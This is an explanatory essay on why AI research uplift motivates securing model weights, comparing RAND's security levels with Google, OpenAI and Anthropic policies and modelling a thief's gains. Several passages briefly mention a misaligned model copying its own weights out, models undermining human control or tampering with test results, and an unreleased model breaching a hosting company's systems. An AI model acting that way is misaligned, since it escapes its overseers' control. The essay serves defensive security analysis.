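# AI research uplift as a reason to secure model weights

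## What research uplift, model weights and security levels are

AI research uplift is the speed-up in AI research that people get from using an AI system while they still direct the work. Several AI developers have promised to guard a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, more closely once the model gives enough of this uplift. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. The main worry is that a rival laboratory, a state or the public could get hold of the weights and build more powerful systems sooner.

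Suppose a laboratory trains a model that lets its staff do in one year the research that used to take them two. If someone steals a copy of the weights, the laboratory may not notice for some time, because its own copy still runs. Meanwhile, whoever has the stolen copy can get the same help with their own research.

In this example people still choose the experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. In AI research automation, AI systems replace AI researchers and do this work themselves. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), since replaced by a 2026 edition, gives an example of each. Its example of uplift is AI progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate, and its example of automation is a model that could run the whole process of AI research and development at a cost competitive with that of people using AI tools. The two can be hard to tell apart. A laboratory could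 double its pace because the model makes every task twice as fast, or because the model does half the work entirely by itself and the other half takes as long as before. The distinction still matters for theft, because uplift only helps a thief who has researchers to speed up, whereas a thief who steals a model capable of full automation might need little more than computing power.

### What the holder of the weights has and a customer lacks

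Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, data and expertise, and the weights are the result. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing such weights from scratch would need those resources too. According to RAND, someone who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. RAND put the cost of running models of that time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

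A paying customer, by contrast, sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and the weights never leave those servers. The developer therefore keeps several kinds of control that it loses over a stolen copy.

A customer buys use of a model by the token, and the developer can cap that use. Someone who holds the weights can run as many copies as the available hardware can support. This is an advantage in research, where a laboratory can set many copies to work on many experiments at once.

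As safeguards, developers train models to refuse certain requests and use filters to check inputs and outputs. The filters run on the developer's machines, so someone who steals the weights does not get them. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. Google's stated reason for protecting weights was that anyone who obtains them may be able to remove every safeguard and use whatever dangerous abilities the model has.

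Further training can also add knowledge and skills to a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it a little more on their own examples), but only on the developer's terms and servers. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model on anything, including a rival laboratory's private code and past experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes possession of the weights as immediate capability, since an adversary can run and fine-tune the model without any research spending of its own. The paper adds that the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

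Finally, a developer can monitor what its customers do and close their accounts. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, noted in a report on open models that when people run a model on their own machines, others are less able to monitor its use and misuse. The agency also pointed out that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Some outside control may therefore remain, since the owner of a data centre can in principle cut off a tenant. A state or rival that has its own data centres can't be cut off this way.

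The total effect of these differences depends on whether the laboratory in the example sells its model. If it does, a rival could already buy much of the uplift, and the theft adds only what a customer cannot get. If the laboratory keeps the model for its own staff, the rival gains all of the uplift from the theft. The second situation may become more common. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that as laboratories approach full automation of research, more of a model's economic value comes from internal research and less from serving customers.

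### Theft, leak and release

Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of weights out of the developer's systems. An outside hacker or an employee could do it. Thiergart and colleagues also include a misaligned model that copies itself out, which they treat as another kind of insider.

The large size of model weights makes them easier to protect. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described an early version of a control that exploits this. The company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief must either move the file very slowly or cause a burst of traffic that security staff can detect and block. For example, a hypothetical two-terabyte file would take about 33 minutes to transfer at one gigabyte per second, a little over two days at ten megabytes per second, and more than seven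 months at 100 kilobytes per second. Such a limit can't stop an employee from explaining a research method in conversation, which is one reason RAND's researchers consider weights easier to protect than algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods for training or running models more efficiently).

A state or company that steals weights will usually want to keep them to itself and not disclose the theft. In a leak, the weights become public and nobody can undo the release. RAND counted one such leak of a leading model, or two on a looser reading, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A theft can also become a leak if the thief later publishes the weights.

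A developer can also publish the weights on purpose, producing an open-weight model that anyone may download. The NTIA stressed that openness comes in degrees, because a developer can release the weights with or without the code and the training data. But the public gets the same weights from a release as from a leak. RAND concluded that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. A developer that considers some weights too dangerous to lose therefore has the same reason not to publish them.

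### Capability thresholds and what they trigger

Strong security is expensive and slows people down, so developers do not apply the strictest measures to every model. Many of them work with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it will add protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' published policies by an organization that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of them. Six of the twelve listed AI research or self-improvement among the risks they covered. (Some of these policies have changed since.)

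Google said it set its thresholds by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then working out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. It planned to test models regularly against an alert level, which should trigger early enough that a model does not cross a threshold unnoticed between tests.

Crossing a threshold can trigger both security measures meant to prevent exfiltration of the weights and safeguards on use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account closures. METR found security measures for the weights in eleven of the twelve policies and safeguards on use in all twelve.

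Safeguards on use depend partly on the security of the weights, because they only bind people who reach the model through the developer and lose most of their force once someone else has a copy. It is also hard to see what a safeguard on use would look like for research uplift. The filters that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 block a narrow class of requests connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Debugging a training run, however, is an ordinary commercial use of a model, and the request reads the same whether it comes from a hospital's data team or a rival laboratory. A developer could restrict who gets access or keep the model in-house, but beyond that, protection seems to depend mostly on securing the weights.

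### RAND's scale

Developers and researchers often use the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* to describe how secure weights are or should be. Its attacker classes, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for "operational capacity"), sort attacks by the people, time and money behind them. Its security levels, SL1 to SL5, sort defences by the attacker class they can stop.

| Security level | Attacker class | Rough upper limit of one operation | Typical cases |
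|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: likely stops amateur attempts | OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2: likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts | OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority targets |
| SL3: likely stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
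| SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

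The scale's classes describe operations, so one actor can appear in more than one class. By RAND's definitions, the most capable states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether a state uses an OC4 or an OC5 operation to try to steal a laboratory's weights depends on how much it wants them.

The budget limit also rises unevenly, by ten times from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but by a hundred times from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND called the classes thresholds along a continuum. Its wording is more cautious for the highest security level, because it defined SL1 to SL4 by what a system can "likely" thwart, but SL5 only by what someone could plausibly claim the system can thwart.

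OC3 is unusual in combining criminal gangs with single employees who already have access. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, though the measures differ. A laboratory at SL2 therefore has no assurance of protection against its own staff.

RAND also listed concrete measures for each level, and every level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND warned that these lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google said that when it cited a RAND level, it meant the principle and not the list. So a developer that promises "SL3" is saying which thieves it intends to stop, but much less about how it will stop them.

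The definitions have not changed since 2024. RAND revised its report in June of that year, but only to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and extend an appendix. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both halves of the scale unchanged, except that they renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 because they were adding a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic secrets. Both sets use the same five attacker classes. A laboratory that wants a given level for its secrets must first reach a suitable level for its weights and then add further measures. Thiergart and colleagues, who lead a non-profit task force of security specialists, have begun to write detailed requirements for SL5. Their first draft, from March 2026, repeats RAND's description of the OC5 attacker nearly word for word.

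RAND did not say which models need which level, and its researchers were explicit that the scale alone cannot settle that. It is still undecided whether research uplift should trigger stronger weight security and, if so, at what level. Google's 2025 framework paired uplift with SL3 and full automation with SL4, while Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory close to full automation as a primary use case for SL5. SL3 is meant to stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, and SL4 a foreign intelligence service. SL3 may be aimed at the wrong thief, because using the stolen copy in the example to speed up research requires data centres and a staff of AI researchers. Few criminal gangs have either, although a gang could sell the copy to a buyer who has both.

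## What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic require, and why

Readers can judge a promise to secure model weights by examining its trigger, duty, stated reason and exceptions. The trigger is the ability or event that starts the duty, and the duty is what the developer must then do. The stated reason shows which danger the developer had in mind, so readers can tell whether the duty would address it. The exceptions are the situations in which the developer may do less, and if they are wide enough, even a demanding duty barely constrains the developer.

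Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all connect AI research ability with weight security, but they differ on every one of these parts. The table compares version 3.1 of Google's framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is its policy on severe risks from its models, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025). Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, but the table includes it because it is a clear example of a fixed link between research ability and a security standard, and because it makes the replacement easier to understand. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's own scale of safeguards, so ASL-3 security is not the same as RAND's SL3.

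| | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | "High": same effect as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | AI R&D-4: the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher |
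| Duty | SL3; a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) for outside release and high-risk internal use | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard | ASL-3 security; a case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| Higher threshold | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | "Critical": fully automated AI research | AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
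| Duty | SL4; a safety case as above | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | At least ASL-4 security; probably a case on misalignment |
| Stated reason at the lower threshold | A thief could progress to more powerful models, and society would have less ability to adapt | Preparation for the Critical level | Development must not outpace the ability to deal with new risks |
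| Exceptions | Other developers' security is no better; similar models are public; open release does more good than harm | Another developer has a comparable system with weaker safeguards, subject to conditions | Another developer passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards |

### What sets off the duty

Google has worded its lower AI research threshold in three ways. In version 1.0, from May 2024, Google set it at a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more hardware). In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google changed the example to AI progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate. Doubling is not necessarily a lower bar than tripling, because the later figure covers all AI progress and the earlier one covers only algorithmic progress. If better methods accounted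 for half of all progress, tripling the pace of that half and leaving the rest unchanged would double the total.

In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google dropped both the figure and the dates. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 make the comparison with "historical rates" instead, which leaves the baseline open. If AI progress was already fast in 2025 and 2026, someone who compares 2027 with those years will find less acceleration than someone who compares it with 2020–2024, and both can say they used historical rates.

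Google also changed the verb, which may matter more. In 2024 the threshold covered a model that "could" accelerate research. Version 2.0 covered one that "can or has been used" to do so, and since version 3.0 the threshold has covered only a model that "has been used" to do so and has sped up progress as a result. Under a literal reading, a newly trained model has not sped anything up yet, so it cannot have crossed the threshold, even though it may be very good at research and would be just as useful to a thief. Google partly makes up for this by setting alert thresholds slightly earlier than the real ones.

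Google also rewrote its higher threshold. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, a model reached it if it could automate the whole process of AI research and development. Since version 3.0, a model reaches it if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI capabilities. If "any team" means every such team, the threshold has changed little, but if replacing a single team is enough, it is much lower.

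OpenAI compares the model with a human assistant instead of measuring the pace of progress. At the High level, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would in effect gain 1,000 research engineers. Its progress might not double, since the new engineers would have to share the existing computing power, so a model could plausibly reach this level before it sped up progress as much as Google's version 2.0 specifies. OpenAI's baseline has the advantage of being fixed at the researchers' own situation in 2024, so the gains from several generations of models add up.

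OpenAI sets two tests for its Critical level, and meeting either is enough. The first is a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. The second, a lagging indicator, is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. OpenAI measures this by the time taken for an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3. Its example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

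Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was about whether a model could replace a junior researcher. That would already automate a small part of AI research, although senior staff would still decide what the model works on. A model that doubled every researcher's speed but couldn't do any one job unaided would cross Google's lower threshold but not Anthropic's.

Anthropic defined the "dramatic acceleration" in its AI R&D-5 threshold as two years of average 2018–2024 progress within a single year, which is close to the rate Google gave for its lower threshold in version 2.0. So for roughly the same speed-up, Google recommended protection against criminal gangs and insiders, while Anthropic required protection against at least states. The two companies measured progress differently, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap in security.

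### What the developer must then do

In version 1.0, Google described five security levels of its own, from ordinary company controls to special hardware on which people generally cannot access the weights. It had not yet decided which level each threshold would require. It promised to hold back a model's development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise testing, so that no model would cross a threshold without appropriate security.

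In version 2.0, Google replaced its own security levels with RAND's and matched SL3 and SL4 to the two research thresholds, a match it has kept since. It also softened the hold, saying only that its response "may involve" one. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google no longer mentions a hold. It lists conditions under which it considers a model acceptable for further development or deployment, including adequate security.

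Google says SL3 might include hardened infrastructure, controls against copying data out, and measures that stop any single person from accessing the weights alone. SL4 might add isolation of the weights, stronger data-centre security and fewer points of entry for an attacker. Google calls both levels recommendations, meaning the minimum that the whole field should apply, and specifically warns that the whole field must adopt SL4. It also concedes that RAND did not design its scale for AI research risks, and says it uses the scale because nothing more useful exists yet.

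OpenAI's High standard is a list of practices, including layered defences, access limited to what a job requires, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, round-the-clock monitoring, mock attacks and independent audits. The controls are supposed to work against external and internal adversaries, but OpenAI doesn't say how capable those adversaries might be, either by RAND level or by attacker class. An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI means to stop a foreign intelligence service or only a criminal gang.

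At the High level for biology and for cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. For cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. For AI self-improvement, its name for this area, it lists only security controls. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI mentions one possible addition, a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at the High level. The report would be a response to models' ability to carry out long chains of harmful actions without human direction, which OpenAI is still studying.

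Anthropic stated more clearly whom its ASL-3 standard should stop. The standard was meant to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against states that target Anthropic in particular. Version 2.2 also excluded the most sophisticated insiders. ASL-4 security was supposed to protect against theft by states. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not require filters or refusals at its research thresholds, although it did require them for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. At AI R&D-4, it also required a written case identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

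OpenAI's wording may change soon. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on its legal obligations, which called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify its Astra model, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new edition of the Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November 2026.

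### The reasons the developers give

Google's first reason was proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to people who would misuse it. In 2024 Google argued that mismanaging a model with research ability could help malicious actors develop advanced AI. The harm would be greater if AI systems by then had the dangerous abilities covered by Google's other thresholds, such as helping with biological attacks. The damage would come from a later model that the thief builds using the stolen one.

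In version 2.0, Google added another reason: the theft of such a model could affect how well society adapts to powerful AI and governs it, possibly for a long time. This seems to apply even if the thief plans no attack, because one more developer moving quickly leaves everyone else less time to adapt. But Google still listed AI research under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

That changed in version 3.0, when Google gave AI research its own section and named two dangers that exist even if nobody steals the weights. Models that are good at AI research may be better at undermining human control, and developers may have a stronger incentive to use them widely, which raises the risk. In version 3.1 Google merged this section with the one on misalignment. It has kept SL3 throughout, but since version 3.0 it has also argued against much costlier security, on the ground that research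 speeds up because of whole workflows and not the model alone.

The reason for SL4 is that anyone with enough computing power and a model that can fully automate research could soon reach abilities far beyond those in Google's other thresholds. Google thinks this could be catastrophic if no effective defence exists, and at this level it accepts that security may substantially slow innovation.

OpenAI uses the High level to prepare for Critical. Large investments in safety research, operations and security must be in place by the time a model reaches Critical, so OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on them when a model reaches High. OpenAI doesn't say in this argument what would happen if someone stole the High model, but it did consider theft in its thinking about security in general. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to tailor security to any model with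 high or critical risk to prevent exfiltration.

The difference affects how much security is enough. Google's reasoning bases this on how much a thief could do with the particular model. OpenAI's bases it on how soon Critical will follow and how long the defences take to build, and gives little weight to the damage from losing the High model. OpenAI's argument might therefore justify strong security for a model that isn't worth stealing, but it doesn't justify guarding a model with valuable research ability if Critical is still far away. OpenAI would need something like Google's argument for that.

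When Anthropic introduced its research thresholds in October 2024, it said that it wanted to keep development from outrunning its ability to address new risks. Weight security relates to this only indirectly. If Anthropic finds that it has lost track of the risks, it can slow down its own research but not that of someone else who has its model.

### When the developers may do less

Google can depart from the recommended security level in three ways. It can judge a model's existing security adequate, for example because that security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar abilities or risks. It can lower the recommendation if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It can also publish the weights if it decides that the benefits of doing so outweigh the risks.

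The exception for public models is reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. The exception for matching other developers is more troubling. If three laboratories have equally capable models, none of them public, and all three have only reached SL2, a thief would gain a great deal by stealing any of the models, yet each laboratory could point to the other two and call its own security adequate. The best defence of the exception is that a thief would go to the least protected laboratory, so a single careful one achieves little at high cost. This argument has some merit, but the exception also makes Google's obligation to meet SL3 depend on how well its competitors protect their models.

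The exception for open release depends on Google's judgement, and Google gives no test for weighing the benefits. But Google has tightened its wording in some respects. In version 2.0 it warned that it might not adopt its protocols unless others did the same, and it dropped this warning in version 3.0. In version 3.0 it put "for example" before its conditions for accepting a model, which left room for unlisted conditions. It removed those words in version 3.1.

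OpenAI's exception comes from the same worry about competitors but is much narrower. It applies only if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. In the example of the three laboratories, OpenAI could not settle for SL2 just because the others had.

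OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leadership can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would then add little risk. It promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

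In version 3 (February 2026), Anthropic made this worry about competitors the basis of its whole policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits mainly to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and reporting regularly on the risks of its models. The policy still sets out which protections each ability calls for, including strong security for models that greatly speed up research, but now mainly as a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate, and no longer promises to pause when it has no significant lead over its competitors.

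Anthropic has at least been open that one company's promise was always going to depend on the others. But it no longer has a fixed rule for how well it will guard a model with a given research ability. To find out, readers have to consult the roadmap and the latest risk report, and Anthropic can revise its plans from one report to the next.

### Why the duty falls on the weights

For most dangerous abilities, developers restrict how people use the model as well as securing its weights. OpenAI's High research threshold is the exception, since it requires only security controls. OpenAI does not explain why, but a reason can be inferred.

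Restrictions on use depend on telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is hardly possible with ordinary research requests. The developer's own staff use the model for research and send such requests all day. If the model refused them, it would be useless for research, and if it answered only when the sender had good intentions, it would need information about the sender that no request contains.

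With uplift, people still direct the research. They choose what to build, how carefully to test it, and who may use the result. The same help may be harmless in one laboratory and dangerous in another, depending on who has the model. A developer cannot control who uses a stolen copy, so on this view it is sensible to prevent the model from being stolen.

The argument depends on three questionable assumptions: that the developer can be trusted with the speed-up, that customers cannot get most of the same help through their accounts, and that the model does only what people direct it to do. If the last assumption is false, the developer also needs to restrict its own internal use of the model.

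Google has always combined weight security with other safeguards. Under version 2.0, a model that crossed the lower research threshold went through the same process as one that could help with weapons, which included safety training, filters and a review before general release. In version 3.0, Google extended the review to large-scale use by its own staff. In version 3.1, it changed "large-scale" to "high-risk", which can cover even a small project if it could lead to severe harm. One of Google's examples of high-risk use is using a model to automate AI research. The safeguards Google has in mind include limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits and further training to make it behave as intended.

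These restrictions on use mainly target the model's behavior rather than the researcher's intentions, so they conflict less than they first appear to with the argument for securing only the weights. A monitor can check whether a model tampers with its own test results without anyone having to judge whether the researcher who set the task is trustworthy. A filter still can hardly tell good research requests from bad ones, but the assumption that people direct the work has weakened. As researchers hand over longer tasks, the model takes more steps that nobody checks, and a misaligned model could do harm during those steps even if its weights stay secure.

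OpenAI has moved in the same direction since its 2025 framework, partly because in 2026 one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a leading model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for each stage of a model's life, with sealed-off test environments during research and close monitoring during internal use.

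The industry-wide limits that OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 reflect the same concern. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If the rewritten Preparedness Framework takes the same approach, its High research threshold will probably require more than security controls.

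Weight security is just as necessary when a developer has safeguards on internal use, because a thief can run the model without the developer's monitors, sealed-off environments or filters. Google has made a similar point since version 3.0, which gives as one reason for security that people may run a stolen model without adequate control and oversight. It also says that weight security guards against a model copying itself out. As models do more of the research themselves, they need more supervision, and a thief would not have the systems that the developer built to supervise them.

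## Working out what a thief would gain

A laboratory that steals the weights of a leading model can use that model straight away. To use it to build a more powerful one, the laboratory has to run it at a useful scale, fit it into its researchers' work, test the resulting ideas, and train a new model with those that hold up. Each step takes resources that don't come with the weights, and a thief that lacks any of them may gain little beyond the stolen model.

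### From stolen weights to a more powerful model

The thief needs chips to run copies of the model. If the thief is a large laboratory, this is probably the easiest requirement to meet. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a rough guide to the proportions. In its version of June 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute (computing power) to run 250,000 copies of its research model, and 25% for experiments. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a thief with a tenth as many chips could still run 25,000 copies on the same 6% share.

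Getting the copies to run well is harder, because the thief's chips may differ from those the developer wrote its software for. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) point out that a laboratory with several kinds of weaker chips has to connect more of them, and its training code becomes slower and more likely to fail.

The model also needs tools, because by itself it only takes in text and produces text. Before it can help much with research, someone has to connect it to the laboratory's code, let it start experiments and read the results, and decide who checks its work.

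Faster research produces more ideas, but testing them also uses compute. If the thief has few chips to spare, its researchers may just accumulate untested ideas. Most ideas that pass their tests also bring no benefit until someone trains a model with them. AI Futures Project added this training step to its forecasting model in 2026, which somewhat lowered its forecasts of how fast AI would accelerate. A thief can shorten the step once by continuing to train the stolen weights instead of starting from scratch, but after that it needs large training runs of its own.

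Some training data is expensive and secret. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine the leading company paying the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers $100 an hour to record themselves solving long problems, which comes to about $4 billion a year. A thief who steals the weights doesn't get the recordings, but the model has already been trained on them and can write new training examples, so the thief still gets part of what the leader paid for.

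Finally, the thief needs skilled staff to direct the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do, so the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit overall progress. For example, suppose a model finishes four fifths of the work instantly and people do the remaining fifth at their old speed. Research then goes five times as fast, and a better model can't speed it up further unless it takes over some of the human share. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal research methods from American companies, but the methods are of little use because Russia has no notable AI project. A stolen model that only assists researchers would be of little use to Russia for the same reason.

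All of this takes time, and meanwhile the leader keeps improving its model. If a thief needs a year to get a stolen model working, the leader may have replaced that model twice by then.

### One-off and continuing gains

The one-off gain is what a thief gets immediately from having a better model than its own. A rival six months behind gets a model it would otherwise have waited six months for, and the gain ends when its own models catch up. Stealing any leading model brings this gain, whatever the model is good at. That is a good reason to protect every leading model, but it doesn't explain why developers should add protection when a model becomes good at AI research.

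A thief could keep gaining from a stolen model by using it to speed up their own AI research. This continuing gain exists only if the model gives research uplift, which is why uplift is a reason to secure the weights.

Suppose the leader has a model that doubles its pace of progress from the 2024 rate, while a rival continues at the 2024 rate and starts six months of progress behind. Over a year, the leader makes 24 months of progress, measured at the 2024 rate, and the rival makes 12, so the lead grows from 6 months to 18.

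| Case | Rival's progress per month | Rival's progress in a year | Leader's lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Theft, half the uplift transfers | 1.5 | 18 | 12 |
| Theft, the whole uplift transfers | 2 | 24 | 6 |

The lead here is the difference between what the leader and its rival can each build by themselves. It excludes the one-off gain of getting the stolen model, because on the day of the theft the rival has a model as good as the leader's but still doesn't know how to make one.

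If the whole uplift transfers, valuing the theft at 12 months of progress is probably too high, because that assumes the rival would otherwise stay at its old pace all year. After six months of ordinary work, the rival would reach the point where the leader started. If it then had a model that doubled its own pace, it would gain 6 months of progress in the first half of the year and 12 in the second, leaving the lead at 12 months instead of 18. The theft would then be worth only 6 months. With a doubling, the continuing gain equals the number of months the rival was behind, so a rival one month behind would gain one month.

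This makes the theft much more valuable to some laboratories than to others. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the top American companies zero to two months apart. The group's later update cited an analysis that put Chinese models about seven months behind. An American competitor would soon have similar research help anyway, while a Chinese laboratory would get that help considerably earlier than if it had to build the model itself.

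Delay reduces the gain further. If the rival takes three months to get the stolen model working, it makes 3 months of progress in that time and 18 in the rest of the year. The lead then ends at 9 months, even though the whole uplift eventually transfers. The leader's uplift may also keep growing. If the leader moves after six months to a model that triples its unaided pace, it gains 30 months over the year. A thief using the old model all year gains 24 and ends up 12 months behind.

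### What happens when the thief has less compute

So far the example has ignored hardware. One simple way to include it is

rate of progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

where labour means all the research work that people and AI systems do, and compute means the computing power available for experiments. Set the leader's labour and compute at 1 before it has the model, so that its rate is also 1. If the model doubles its research labour, the rate rises to the square root of 2, or 1.41. Twice the labour brings only 41% more progress, because the number of chips hasn't changed.

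A thief with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would progress at a rate of 0.32 without the stolen model and 0.45 with it. This is the same 41% speedup, but from a much lower starting point, so over a year the stolen model adds only about 1.6 months of progress. If the thief starts six months behind the leader, it ends the year 17.6 months behind with the theft and 19.2 without it.

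The one-off gain is worth far more to this thief. At a rate of 0.32, it would need 19 months to make up six months of progress by itself. So a laboratory short of chips has a strong reason to steal a leading model, but most of that reason would remain even if the model gave no research uplift.

The formula assumes that labour and compute matter equally, and that a laboratory can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. It also assumes that ideas don't get harder to find and that twice as many researchers don't get in each other's way. With the same compute, a laboratory needs four times the labour to double its pace, so a model that doubles progress, as in the first example, has to help researchers much more than one that doubles their labour.

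The formula can also overstate the thief's gain, because it assumes that the model doubles the thief's labour as it does the leader's, although the thief has only a tenth of the chips to run it on. If the leader's copies do as much work as its whole staff, and the thief can run only a tenth as many, the thief's labour rises by 10% and its rate goes from 0.32 to 0.33. Whether the rise in labour is closer to 10% or to a doubling depends on how people use the model. Occasional help with debugging takes little hardware, but running many copies on their own all day takes a lot.

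### The dispute over compute

Researchers disagree about how easily labour can make up for missing compute. Better research labour may let a laboratory design smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. Sceptics reply that ideas must eventually be tested at large scale, and that better labour cannot replace those tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute. Above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily. The formula with the two square roots has an elasticity of exactly 1.

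Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu treated raw compute as the input, it looked as if companies were replacing labour with compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even though each unit of compute became cheaper. When they used the number of such experiments as the input instead, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

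The two estimates lead to very different conclusions about theft. The table shows the results of using each in the general version of the formula, with labour and compute weighted equally and the same thief, who has a tenth of the leader's compute. The leader's rate without its model is 1 in every case.

| How well labour replaces compute | Leader with its model | Thief without it | Thief with it | Thief's extra progress in a year |
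|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity 2.58) | 1.47 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 4.3 months |
| Partly (elasticity 1) | 1.41 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.6 months |
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |

If labour replaces compute easily, the theft raises the thief's pace from less than a third of the leader's to more than half. If labour can't replace compute at all, nobody gains from research uplift, including the leader. A developer that has measured a large speed-up in its own research can therefore rule out this extreme compute limit, at least for its own amount of hardware. A thief with far fewer chips might still run into it.

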